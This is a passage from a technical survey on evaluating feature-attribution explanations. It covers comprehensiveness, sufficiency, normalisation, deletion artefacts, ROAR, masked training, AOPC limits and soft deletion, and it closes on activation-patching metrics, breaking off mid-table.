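Human rationales often scored badly, for different reasons. In one abusive comment, the annotators marked one insult and missed another. The marked insult was enough for the model to make its prediction, so sufficiency was 1.0, but the other insult was also enough, so comprehensiveness was only 0.001. The low comprehensiveness correctly showed that the rationale was incomplete. In another case, the model had to compare a sentence about a man who "sits" on a couch with one about a man "laying" on it. The annotators marked those two words, which a person would accept as the contradiction. Sufficiency was only 0.002 because the model could not recognise the contradiction from the two words alone.

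The most important case here comes from 115,859 comments by Wikipedia editors, labelled for personal attacks. Annotators highlighted the attacks in about a thousand of them. They marked about 35% of the words on average in comments that contained an attack and under 5% in harmless ones, which usually had nothing to mark. The rationale for the harmless comment "makes sense. have a good one." scored 0.971 on sufficiency and 0.0 on comprehensiveness.

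Both numbers follow from the formulas when the rationale is empty. Keeping only the rationale leaves an empty text, for which the model's probability of "no attack" is just 0.029 lower than for the full comment. Sufficiency is one minus that difference, or 0.971. Removing an empty rationale leaves the comment unchanged, so the probability stays the same and comprehensiveness is zero for any model.

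The rationale scores 0.971 for an output the model gives by default, so, like the birth control pills, it accompanies an outcome that would have happened anyway. The default output need not be probable. If the model gave "no attack" a probability of 0.6 both for the comment and for an empty text, sufficiency would be a perfect 1.

The empty rationale is arguably correct, since the model plausibly predicts "no attack" because the comment contains no insults, and no word in the comment is responsible for that. But sufficiency cannot confirm this explanation. If the rationale had been "good" or "makes sense", the model would presumably still have predicted "no attack", and sufficiency would have been about as high. Deleting words cannot show that a prediction depends on the absence of insults. Testing that would require adding an insult and checking whether the prediction changes.

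Some researchers record only whether the predicted class changes, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. This does not help with default classes, since an empty rationale for "no attack" leaves the class the same and so gets a perfect sufficiency score. For comprehensiveness, this measure puts confident predictions at a disadvantage. Deleting "superb" from the film review scores zero because the class does not change, whereas a much smaller drop in probability would change the class of a prediction that started at 0.55.

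### Subtracting the default

Carton and colleagues corrected for the default with the null difference, the gap that sets the ceiling on any fall in probability:

null difference = max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | empty text))

They then rescale both metrics:

normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency of r − sufficiency of the empty rationale) / (1 − sufficiency of the empty rationale)

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness of r / comprehensiveness of the whole text

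The two denominators are the same number, the null difference. If the probability with the rationale alone lies between the empty-text and full-text probabilities, normalised sufficiency simplifies to

(p(ŷ | r alone) − p(ŷ | empty text)) / (p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | empty text))

Normalised sufficiency is the share of the gap between the classifier's output on no text and on the full text that the rationale closes. Normalised comprehensiveness is the share of that gap that is lost when the rationale is deleted. Carton and colleagues limit both to between 0 and 1.

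If the film-review classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.50 when it receives no text, the null difference is 0.45. On Carton and colleagues' version of sufficiency, the useless rationale "script" scores a mediocre-looking 0.57 before normalisation and 0.04 after it. "Superb" has a normalised score of 0.89 on sufficiency and 0.22 on comprehensiveness, and the two adjectives together score 0.98 and 0.89. For the harmless Wikipedia comment, normalisation lowers the empty rationale's sufficiency from 0.971 to exactly zero.

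With RoBERTa, the correction changed some of the results by class and left others alone:

- Rationales for "no attack" turned out to be barely more informative than an empty text, which agrees with their low comprehensiveness.
- In FEVER, the dataset of claims to check, rationales for "refutes" had scored higher on comprehensiveness than rationales for "supports". Normalisation closed this gap, so the likely cause was a model that leaned towards "supports" before reading any evidence.
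- In Movie (film reviews) and MultiRC (questions about short passages), rationales for the negative or false class still had higher comprehensiveness after normalisation. A bias towards one class therefore does not explain these gaps. Carton and colleagues suspect an interaction between the task and what the model learned.

Normalisation also explained why human rationales had unexpectedly scored lower on sufficiency for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or the random forest on five of the six datasets. The weaker models' probabilities changed little whatever the input, which had raised their sufficiency scores.

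Normalisation introduces a new bias, because dividing by a small null difference magnifies small changes. If the probability is 0.55 with the full text and 0.50 with none, a rationale whose removal lowers the probability by 0.04 gets a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.8. If the full-text probability is 0.95 instead, the same drop gets 0.09. Carton and colleagues found this problem with logistic regression on short film-review snippets. The model's probabilities were often between 0.5 and 0.7, so its null differences were small and its normalised scores were very high. Normalisation can therefore inflate the scores of explanations for uncertain predictions. If the null difference is zero, the formulas divide by zero and the score is undefined.

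### Lost evidence or a strange input?

The null difference rests on the assumption that the probability for an empty text shows what the model predicts without evidence. But a classifier trained on complete reviews has never received an empty one, or a fragment like "Clever script, acting". Texts with words removed are out-of-distribution, so the probability may fall because the model lost important evidence or merely because the input is unusual. This is the main objection to deletion metrics, and it applies to both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

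In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the effect could be for images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, with a constant colour. A standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new networks from scratch on images altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network could not use it in that form.

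Their remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds this second step into the test. An attribution method ranks the pixels of every image, and the researcher replaces the top-ranked ones in both the training and test sets, then trains a new network on the altered images. The better the ranking, the further the new network's accuracy should fall. Hooker and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset with sixteen features, only four of them informative, and ranked the twelve useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this worst possible ranking look good. When they retrained, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features had been removed and the informative ones started to go.

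On photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a related method all seemed to work without retraining the network. Under ROAR, they were no better than a random ranking, and usually worse. Some methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, by squaring them before averaging or by taking their variance, beat the random ranking by a wide margin.

Retraining takes a lot of compute. The study needed 2,700 training runs, five on each of 540 altered datasets. The network being tested is also different from the one that was explained. And because ROAR measures accuracy over a whole test set, it cannot be used to evaluate the explanation of a single prediction, which is usually what the person receiving an explanation cares about.

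Redundancy causes another difficulty, which *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) illustrates with the film review "The movie is great. I really liked it." A model may rely on "great" alone. If the explanation correctly names "great" and the researcher masks it, a retrained model can learn to use "liked" instead, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful explanation looks useless. The paper's fix is to recompute the attribution scores after each retraining, so that "liked" ranks highest and is masked next. In tests of this version on eight datasets and two types of model, no attribution method was consistently the most faithful.

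Retraining does not guarantee a sound ranking either. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) improved ROAR scores by processing the heat maps without using the model or the data, so the processing could not have added information about how the model decides. They traced the gain to blur, since smoother maps tend to score better.

### Training the model on masked text

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) thought the usual objection to deleting words was slightly wrong. A given trained model's confidence falls because someone removed the words and that model responds to their removal in that way. A model trained on inputs with missing words might respond differently, but it would be a different model.

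In their view, part of an attribution score is arbitrary, though readers expect it to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with a special mask symbol and compares the two outputs. The classifier never saw the symbol in training, so its output for the symbol depends largely on its random initial weights and other settings. That output then affects the explanation of every word.

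Hase and colleagues change how the original model is trained instead of training a new one for each explanation method. They double each training batch by adding a copy of every text with the same label but most of its words masked at random. The model has then already trained on incomplete texts before anyone tests an explanation on it, and researchers can grade explanations of single predictions by the model actually in use.

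The change improved accuracy by up to 22.9 percentage points on texts with words removed, and lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Hase and colleagues tested a simple search that tries random sets of words and keeps the best-scoring set. With the change, the comprehensiveness of its rationales on BoolQ fell from 55.78 to 31.62 (they multiply the scores by 100). On a dataset of sentence pairs, its sufficiency rose from −1.54 to 15.38, where lower is better. They argue that odd fragments of text can easily push a model without masked training to extreme confidence, so a search can find fragments that score well.

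That is probably right, but the comparison involves two different models. Training on masked text teaches a model to manage without any particular word, which may lead it to spread its reliance over more words. Lower comprehensiveness would then partly reflect a more robust model, so we shouldn't attribute all 24 points to the strangeness of the altered text.

How words are removed still matters when the model can't be retrained. Hase and colleagues compared five methods and found that replacing words with the mask symbol, or hiding them from the network's attention, disturbed ordinary models least. Deleting words entirely, as Carton and colleagues did, lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than the best alternative.

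Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) extended masked training in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They masked half of each batch, at rates from 0 to 100%, and left the other half intact. This did not reduce ordinary performance on 16 datasets, though training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. They also masked every word in the input to models trained in the usual way. The only information left was the text's length, so these models should have done at least as well as always guessing the most common class, but they did worse. The probability that enters the null difference can therefore be a poor guide to what a model would predict without evidence, unless the model was trained on masked text.

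The method suits masked language models such as RoBERTa, which are pretrained with a mask token. Models that generate text one token at a time have no mask token, and Madsen, Reddy and Chandar leave them to future work.

### Deletion can create a default

Removing parts of an input may also push predictions towards a particular class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) call this missingness bias in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. In one of their examples, a classifier correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the prediction to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible.

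This connects the out-of-distribution objection to credit for default outputs. If any deletion makes "healthy" more likely, both scores depend little on the explanation. Almost any rationale for "healthy" will look sufficient, and rationales for "tumour" will get high comprehensiveness even when they select the wrong region, because blacking out that region also lowers the probability of "tumour".

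Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without changing the model. They fit a linear adjustment to its logits so that masked inputs lead to the same class as the originals. For two classes the adjustment has only six parameters, and it works with any model whose logits are available. In their tests on brain scans, LIME and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) had better sufficiency after the correction. This is weak evidence that the explanations improved, since sufficiency is better when masked inputs keep the original prediction, and the adjustment was fitted to make them do so.

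Other repairs fall between these two in the effort they require. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes a model so that altered inputs are closer to its training data, and reports better evaluations than earlier metrics on several types of data. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that Zhao and Aletras introduced in 2023. These keep every word in place but set a random part of its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, to zero. The amount kept depends on the word's attribution score. The text keeps its length, but partly zeroed embeddings may also be unlike the model's training data. In Hase and colleagues' comparison, setting whole embeddings to zero was up to 10.45 points worse than using the mask symbol.

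Hsia and colleagues showed that changing a model's behaviour only on cut-up texts can sharply raise its faithfulness scores, while its predictions and explanations for ordinary texts stay the same. They trained a detector to distinguish complete texts, rationales, and texts with the rationale removed, which is easy because the three look so different. Their program returns the original model's prediction for a complete text, full confidence in the predicted class for a rationale, and zero confidence in that class for a text without its rationale. With this program, even randomly chosen words scored higher than the real attribution methods did on the unaltered model.

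Nobody is likely to build such a program by accident, but two models can agree on every complete text and still differ on fragments just because their training started from different random numbers. Their explanations will then get different scores.

Researchers now apply both metrics to large language models, which are the hardest to retrain. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses them to test whether explanations stay faithful after engineers remove some of a model's attention layers. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) computes them for six models and acknowledges that deleting tokens can make the input unlike the text a model was trained on. It notes that many implementations substitute a baseline token instead, which preserves the text's length but does not make it ordinary text.

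## Comparing scores across models and methods: unequal ranges and unequal deletions

Researchers often use comprehensiveness and sufficiency to compare models, for example to show that a new way of training makes classifiers easier to explain. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies from leading machine-learning venues that do this. They consider the comparisons unreliable because the best and worst possible scores differ between models. Comparing attribution methods on a single model largely avoids this problem, but some newer metrics delete more text for one method than for another, which can make those comparisons unfair too.

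### Two perfect explanations with different scores

The eleven studies rely on AOPC, the average change in a model's output as features disappear one after another. For an input x with N features,

AOPC = (1/N) × Σ [f(x) − f(x without the first i features)], summed over i from 1 to N

Here f is the model's output, usually the probability of the predicted class, and the attribution scores set the order in which features are removed. Comprehensiveness removes the highest-scoring features first, and a higher value is better. Sufficiency removes the lowest-scoring features first, and a lower value is better because the important features stay longest and should keep the output high.

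Edin and colleagues built two linear models, each with four features that are either 0 or 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

With all four features at 1, both models output 1.0. In a linear model, the correct attribution for a feature is its weight times its value, so both explanations are exact. Removing the features of f₁ from most to least important lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. For f₂, the totals are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The explanation for f₂ scores higher only because f₂ relies mostly on one feature.

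A flawed explanation of one model can even score higher than a perfect explanation of the other. If an explanation of f₂ swaps the two most important features, its comprehensiveness is 0.775, which is still above the 0.75 of a perfect explanation of f₁.

Edin and colleagues' other two models combine features with logical operations. One outputs 0.7 if x₁ or x₂ is present, plus 0.3 if x₃ or x₄ is present. The other replaces each "or" with "and". Multiplying weights by values no longer gives correct attributions for these models, so Edin and colleagues tried removing the features in every possible order and recorded the best scores.

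| Model | Falls in output, in the best order for comprehensiveness | Best comprehensiveness | Best sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ (weight spread out) | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| f₂ (weight concentrated) | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| OR | 0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.325 |
| AND | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.925 | 0.65 |

In the OR model, removing one feature of a pair has no effect because the other is enough. In the AND model, removing either feature eliminates the pair's whole contribution. No explanation of the OR model can score above 0.60 on comprehensiveness, while even the worst explanation of the AND model scores 0.65.

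### Where output probability comes in

The four toy models differ in how many features they use and how they combine them, but each outputs 1.0 with all the features and 0 with none. The null difference is therefore 1 for each model, and dividing by it would change nothing. So ranges can differ even when the output probability is the same.

Output probability also affects the range, through the ceiling effect. If f₁ gave 0.6 times its usual output on every input, each fall in output would shrink by the same factor, and the perfect explanation would score 0.45 instead of 0.75. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) describes normalising AOPC as a way to make it less sensitive to the model's original confidence.

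Real classifiers do not scale their outputs so evenly. In the earlier example, where each feature adds 2 to a logit of −4, the AOPC is 0.10 with one feature present, 0.43 with two, 0.67 with three and 0.60 with four. It rises with the starting probability at first, then drops slightly when that probability is near 1, where removing the first feature has little effect. The number of features also changes with the probability, so the example does not separate their effects.

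Text length affects which cause matters more. Suppose four words contribute equally to an output that falls from 1 to 0, and the other words have no effect. AOPC can range from 0.5 to 0.7 in a five-word text and from 0.025 to 0.985 in a 100-word text, because the best order removes the four words first and the worst order removes them last. So when a model uses only a few words of a long text, the upper limit is close to the null difference, and differences between models come mainly from their starting and default probabilities. The number of words used matters much more in short texts.

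### Rescaling by the best and worst scores

Edin and colleagues' solution is to place each score between the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal could give for that model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

This is the form in the paper's algorithm. The printed equation subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would make every score zero or negative and does not match the reported results. With the algorithm's form, the perfect explanations of f₁ and f₂ both get 1 on comprehensiveness and 0 on sufficiency. The flawed explanation of f₂ drops to 0.77.

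Finding the exact limits means trying every order, and even 12 words have about 479 million orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds several promising orders at once. It first tries removing each feature and keeps the B features whose removal lowers the output most. It then extends each of these orders with every remaining feature, keeps the B orders with the largest running totals, and repeats this until no features are left. A second search keeps the smallest totals to find the lower limit.

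With B = 5, the calculation for BERT, a widely used language model, took about a minute for a text with 100 features and ten minutes for one with 512. B = 5 was enough for most datasets, but models trained on AG-News, a collection of news articles, needed B = 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that removing some words there has an effect only if other words are removed too. The OR model shows how a narrow search could then go wrong. With B = 1, all four possible first removals tie at zero. If the search starts with x₃, it removes x₄ next and ends with an upper limit of 0.4 instead of 0.6, and an upper limit that is too low makes explanations look better than they are.

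*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses a correction that takes less computation, dividing each score by the score of a random baseline. For comprehensiveness, this cancels any uniform scaling of the output, because the random score changes by the same factor. But it does not correct for the number of features. A random order gives an average AOPC of 0.625 for both f₁ and f₂, so their perfect explanations would still get different scores, 1.20 and 1.44.

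### How much the rankings change

To see how much the limits vary in practice, Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models of four types, trained on five datasets, with eight attribution methods. On 339 short Yelp reviews, the average upper limit was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A comprehensiveness of 0.25 is therefore nearly the best possible for the first model but poor for the second. The models differ in confidence, default output and use of words, so this gap cannot be attributed to output probability alone.

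They then ranked the models and the methods before and after normalisation. The table gives Kendall rank correlations for the longer texts. A value of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means as many pairs swapped places as kept their order.

| Dataset | Models, by comprehensiveness | Models, by sufficiency | Methods, by comprehensiveness | Methods, by sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
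| SST2 (film-review sentences) | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News (news articles) | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually changed the order of the models much more than the order of the methods. A correlation of 0.25 means that three pairs of models swapped for every five that kept their order, whereas at 0.81, the lowest correlation for methods, only about one pair in ten swapped. However, the 0.25 is for AG-News, which had only three models, so a single swap has a large effect. SNLI also had only three models, and their order by sufficiency did not change. The correlations of 0.47 and 0.43 for sufficiency are better evidence because they come from six models.

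Shanklin and colleagues point out that adding a constant to a metric, or multiplying it by a positive constant, does not change how it ranks explanations, provided the constants depend only on the model and the input. Normalised AOPC meets this condition, so it must rank the methods on any single text exactly as plain AOPC does, which is why their order is stable.

Normalisation can still change which method has the higher average over many texts. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.10 on a text where the possible scores span 0.8, and loses by 0.06 on a text where they span 0.2. Method A has the higher plain average. After normalisation, A leads by 0.125 on the first text and B leads by 0.30 on the second, so B has the higher average. Plain averages therefore give more weight to texts where the output can fall further, which can favour methods that do well on confident predictions even when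 all methods are applied to the same model. Normalisation gives each text the same range, but it also magnifies small differences on texts with a narrow range, much as dividing by a small null difference does.

Some differences between models remain after normalisation for unequal ranges. On long Yelp reviews, the best attribution method, DecompX, had a comprehensiveness of 0.63 for a BERT model trained on film reviews and 0.29 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Normalisation changed the scores to 0.75 and 0.44, so most of the gap remained. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model fits the assumptions of attribution methods less well, for example because its features do not act independently, but they did not test this.

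In one of the eleven studies, Hase and colleagues found that masked training lowered the comprehensiveness of searched rationales on BoolQ. Because the search kept the highest-scoring rationale, its score estimates the upper limit of comprehensiveness. The drop therefore shows that this limit was lower for the model trained with masking, not that its explanations were less faithful.

### Soft deletion

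Comparisons between methods on one model have another weakness, because the standard metrics use attribution scores only to rank the words. Two methods that rank the words identically get the same result, even if one scores the top word slightly higher than the next and the other scores it ten times as high. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) introduced soft deletion to account for the size of the scores and to make the altered texts more like real ones.

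Soft sufficiency keeps each number in a word's embedding with a probability equal to the word's attribution score. Soft comprehensiveness uses one minus the score instead. A word with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its embedding in the first test and 20% in the second. Zhao and Aletras then divide by the null difference, using an input with every embedding set to zero as the empty text.

One test of the metrics, covering four datasets and five attribution methods, counted how often each metric rated a method's explanation above random scores. Soft comprehensiveness did so 52.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for ordinary comprehensiveness. Soft sufficiency did so 46.2% of the time, compared with 34.9% for ordinary sufficiency. Soft deletion was clearly an improvement, but chance would give 50%. The count is somewhat harsh because ties count as failures, but even the best of the four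 metrics barely distinguished real explanations from random ones.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a further problem when they used soft deletion on language models that generate text. In the version they examined, each word's embedding either survives whole, with a probability equal to the word's score, or becomes zero. The metric then compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token before and after deletion. It uses the Hellinger distance, D, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

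soft sufficiency = max(0, D(all words zeroed) − D(important words kept)) / D(all words zeroed)

soft comprehensiveness = D(important words zeroed) / D(all words zeroed)

Higher is better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Each word's score is its chance of being kept in the sufficiency test, so the average score is the expected share of the text that is kept. A method with higher scores overall keeps more text in that test and deletes more in the comprehensiveness test, which tends to help it in both. In the extreme case, a heat map that gives every word a score of 1 keeps the whole text in one test and deletes all of it in the other, so it scores 1 on both metrics without distinguishing between words. The ordinary metrics prevent this by limiting how many words a rationale may contain.

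The effect was large in practice. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, five gradient-based methods kept between 18 and 21 words on average, while random scores kept 80. Grad-ELLM, an attribution method Huang and Chan propose in the same paper, kept 62. Grad-ELLM had the highest soft sufficiency, 0.138, but random scores came second with 0.132, and no other method scored above 0.091. Huang and Chan accept that their method benefited from the bias.

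### Keeping the same share of text

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each heat map so that the average score equals a target π. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve as the final score.

A three-word example shows what the correction does. Each score in heat map B is exactly half the corresponding score in heat map A, and the target is 0.5.

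| Heat map | Chance that each word survives the sufficiency test | Expected number of words kept |
|---|---|---|
| A (α = 1) | 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 | 1.5 |
| B, uncorrected | 0.45, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.75 |
| B, corrected (α ≈ 0.45) | 0.70, 0.54, 0.26 | 1.5 |

After the correction, B keeps as much text as A but distributes it more evenly, so its least important word is kept more than twice as often as in A. A and B can therefore get different results even though the relative importance of every word is the same in both. That is reasonable if an attribution score is meant to be a calibrated probability that a word matters, which is how Huang and Chan treat it, but many attribution methods do not define their scores that way.

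Random scores sometimes ranked first or second even when every method deleted the same amount of text. In an earlier version of the paper, Grad-ELLM had the best average sufficiency on both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but random scores came second on Llama, with 0.379 to Grad-ELLM's 0.401. On Mistral, random scores had the best comprehensiveness, 0.548, ahead of Grad-ELLM's 0.491. Huang and Chan suggested that Mistral relies less on a few key words, so deleting words at random disrupts it more. The out-of-distribution objection offers another explanation, since the metric counts any change in the output, whether lost evidence or an unusual input caused it.

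The revised version reports that Grad-ELLM has strong comprehensiveness on these models and that no method dominates on sufficiency. In one of its tests, Huang and Chan froze Llama's attention weights at their values for the original text, so that deleting a word removed its content without redirecting the model's attention to other words. Random scores then had the lowest average sufficiency and the second-lowest comprehensiveness, which suggests that redirected attention may account for some of their earlier success.

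On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, with attention free to change, random scores had an average sufficiency of 0.510, well below the 0.590 to 0.619 of the other methods. They still beat three established methods, including integrated gradients, on comprehensiveness. Grad-ELLM had the highest comprehensiveness at 0.420, just ahead of attention weights at 0.416. That lead means little, because Huang and Chan chose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines based on its results on these same metrics.

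The correction also leaves the denominator of soft comprehensiveness unchanged. The score exceeds 1 whenever deleting part of the text changes the output more than deleting all of it. In the earlier version's results for Llama-3.1-8B, Grad-ELLM's score on BoolQ was 2.462, and the result for random scores was 2.381. Value Zeroing, a method that zeroes one token at a time and measures the effect, had the lowest comprehensiveness on four of the five datasets and the highest, 2.396, on the fifth. That one result raised its average to 0.706, above the average of 0.430 for attention weights, which scored higher on the other four datasets.

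The denominator is small when removing the text barely changes the model's predictions, as with a default output. Explanations of such outputs score low on plain comprehensiveness but can score very high on the soft version, which divides by that small change.

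## Locating a behaviour inside a model: probability against logit difference

Attribution scores can also measure how much each component inside a model contributed to an output. The language models in these experiments are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. To test a component, researchers replace its output with a different one and see how the prediction changes. They usually measure the change on the probability scale or as a logit difference, and the choice affects which components look important.

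### Three runs of the same model

The standard technique is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". The researcher runs the model three times:

1. **Clean run.** The model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the output of every component, known as its activation.
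2. **Corrupted run.** The model processes "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome".
3. **Patched run.** The model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the one from the clean run.

If "Paris" is more likely in the patched run than in the corrupted run, the component carries information that helps produce "Paris". Repeating the patched run for every component shows which components carry such information.

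The corrupted prompt determines which components patching can locate. Both prompts here are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so patching a component that only handles English grammar has no effect. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead locate the components that track the language of the prompt.

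### Three ways to score a patch

Suppose that the clean run gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 and "Rome" 0.01, and that the corrupted run gives the reverse. Researchers score a patch in one of three ways:

probability effect = P(Paris) in the patched run − P(Paris) in the corrupted run

normalised logit difference = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

KL effect = D(clean ‖ corrupted) − D(clean ‖ patched)

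LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", which is −4.5 in the corrupted run and 4.5 in the clean run. After normalisation, 0 means that the patch had no effect and 1 means that it restored the clean result. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the whole vocabulary:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) × ln(P(t) / Q(t)), summed over all tokens t

KL divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to tokens that P favours. For all three metrics, a higher score means that the patch restored more of the clean behaviour. A full recovery would score 0.89 on probability, 1 on normalised logit difference and 4.0 on KL divergence.

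### Sharper maps from probability

Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of these choices. One of their tests examined Kevin Meng and colleagues' 2022 hypothesis that models retrieve facts in their early and middle MLP layers while processing the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts, and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. They summed the effects over all layers, then divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

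| How the researchers corrupted the prompt | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject with a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding random noise to the subject's embeddings | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject was replaced, probability made the last token look more than four times as important as the middle ones, while logit difference made it look only slightly more important. With noise, the two metrics ranked the positions differently. Using only probability would have given much stronger support for the hypothesis.

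The likely reason is that probability is an S-shaped function of the logit. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and hides effects elsewhere, which makes the maps too sharp. Probability gives higher scores to patches that move an answer through the steep part of the curve, whether or not the answer was probable at the start.

### Heads that suppress the right answer

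Probability can also miss components that work against an output. The best-known example comes from a name-completion task, in which the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a set of attention heads, called a circuit, that GPT-2 small uses to do this. Two of these heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head), lower the logit of the right name.

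Zhang and Nanda corrupted 500 such prompts by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. Logit difference and KL divergence detected both suppressing heads, but probability missed head 11.10.

They explain the miss with arithmetic. In the corrupted run, "Mary" has an average probability of only 0.03. Patching in a suppressing head lowers this, but a probability cannot go below zero, so the effect cannot be stronger than −0.03. The average effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, which puts the cutoff at −0.027. A head therefore has to push the probability of "Mary" below 0.003 to be detected. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so it removed almost three quarters of the remaining probability but missed the cutoff.

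This difficulty does not arise for a head that supports the right answer. In the table below, one head divides the odds of "Mary" by four and another multiplies them by four. If the other logits stay fixed, the two heads change the logit of "Mary" by 1.39 in opposite directions.

| Probability of "Mary" before the patch | Fall caused by the suppressing head | Rise caused by the supporting head |
|---|---|---|
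| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.13 | 0.094 | 0.244 |
| 0.03 | 0.022 | 0.080 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.0015 |

At a probability of 0.03, the supporting head scores 3.6 times as high as the suppressing head. The supporting head easily passes the upper cutoff of 0.033, but the suppressing head goes undetected even though its effect is equally strong.

The two other low starting points also come from Zhang and Nanda's experiments. When they corrupted the prompt with noise, "Mary" kept an average probability of 0.13, and the probability metric detected both suppressing heads. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" was only 0.0005, and the metric detected neither head, although logit difference still worked.

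Patching in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, does not solve the problem. Suppose the clean run gives "Mary" a probability of 0.97 even though a suppressing head has divided its odds by four. Removing that head's influence raises the probability by only 0.022, to 0.992. Suppressing heads are therefore hard to find when the starting probability is very low in one direction or very high in the other. In both cases, an explanation based on probability can make the model's support for its answer look more one-sided than it is.

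Noise leaves more room for a fall, but it can also distort the results. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the right name directed 0.58 of their attention to it on average. With noise, they directed 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that normally guide them recovered the full logit difference after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although other evidence shows that it helps. The out-of-distribution objection applies here too, which is why Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping names where possible.

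### The case against logit difference

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference over probability. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust it most when metrics disagree, partly because each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total from which the model computes its logits. A component can therefore easily add 1 to a logit difference regardless of what the other components do, but it cannot easily add 0.2 to a probability in the same way.

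Logit difference is unaffected by anything that raises the logits of both answers equally, such as a head that raises the logits of all names by the same amount. Leaving out that head is appropriate when explaining why the model outputs "Mary" rather than "John", but the head is an important part of why it outputs a name at all. As with any contrastive explanation, what counts as relevant depends on the chosen alternative.

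Heimersheim and Nanda describe a worse problem: a patch can improve the logit difference by damaging the model. The corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only disrupts the model will lower the wrong answer's logit and improve the difference. The table shows this for the Eiffel Tower example, assuming a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

| Result of the patch | P(Paris) | P(Rome) | Probability effect | Normalised logit difference | KL effect |
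|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 1 | 4.0 |
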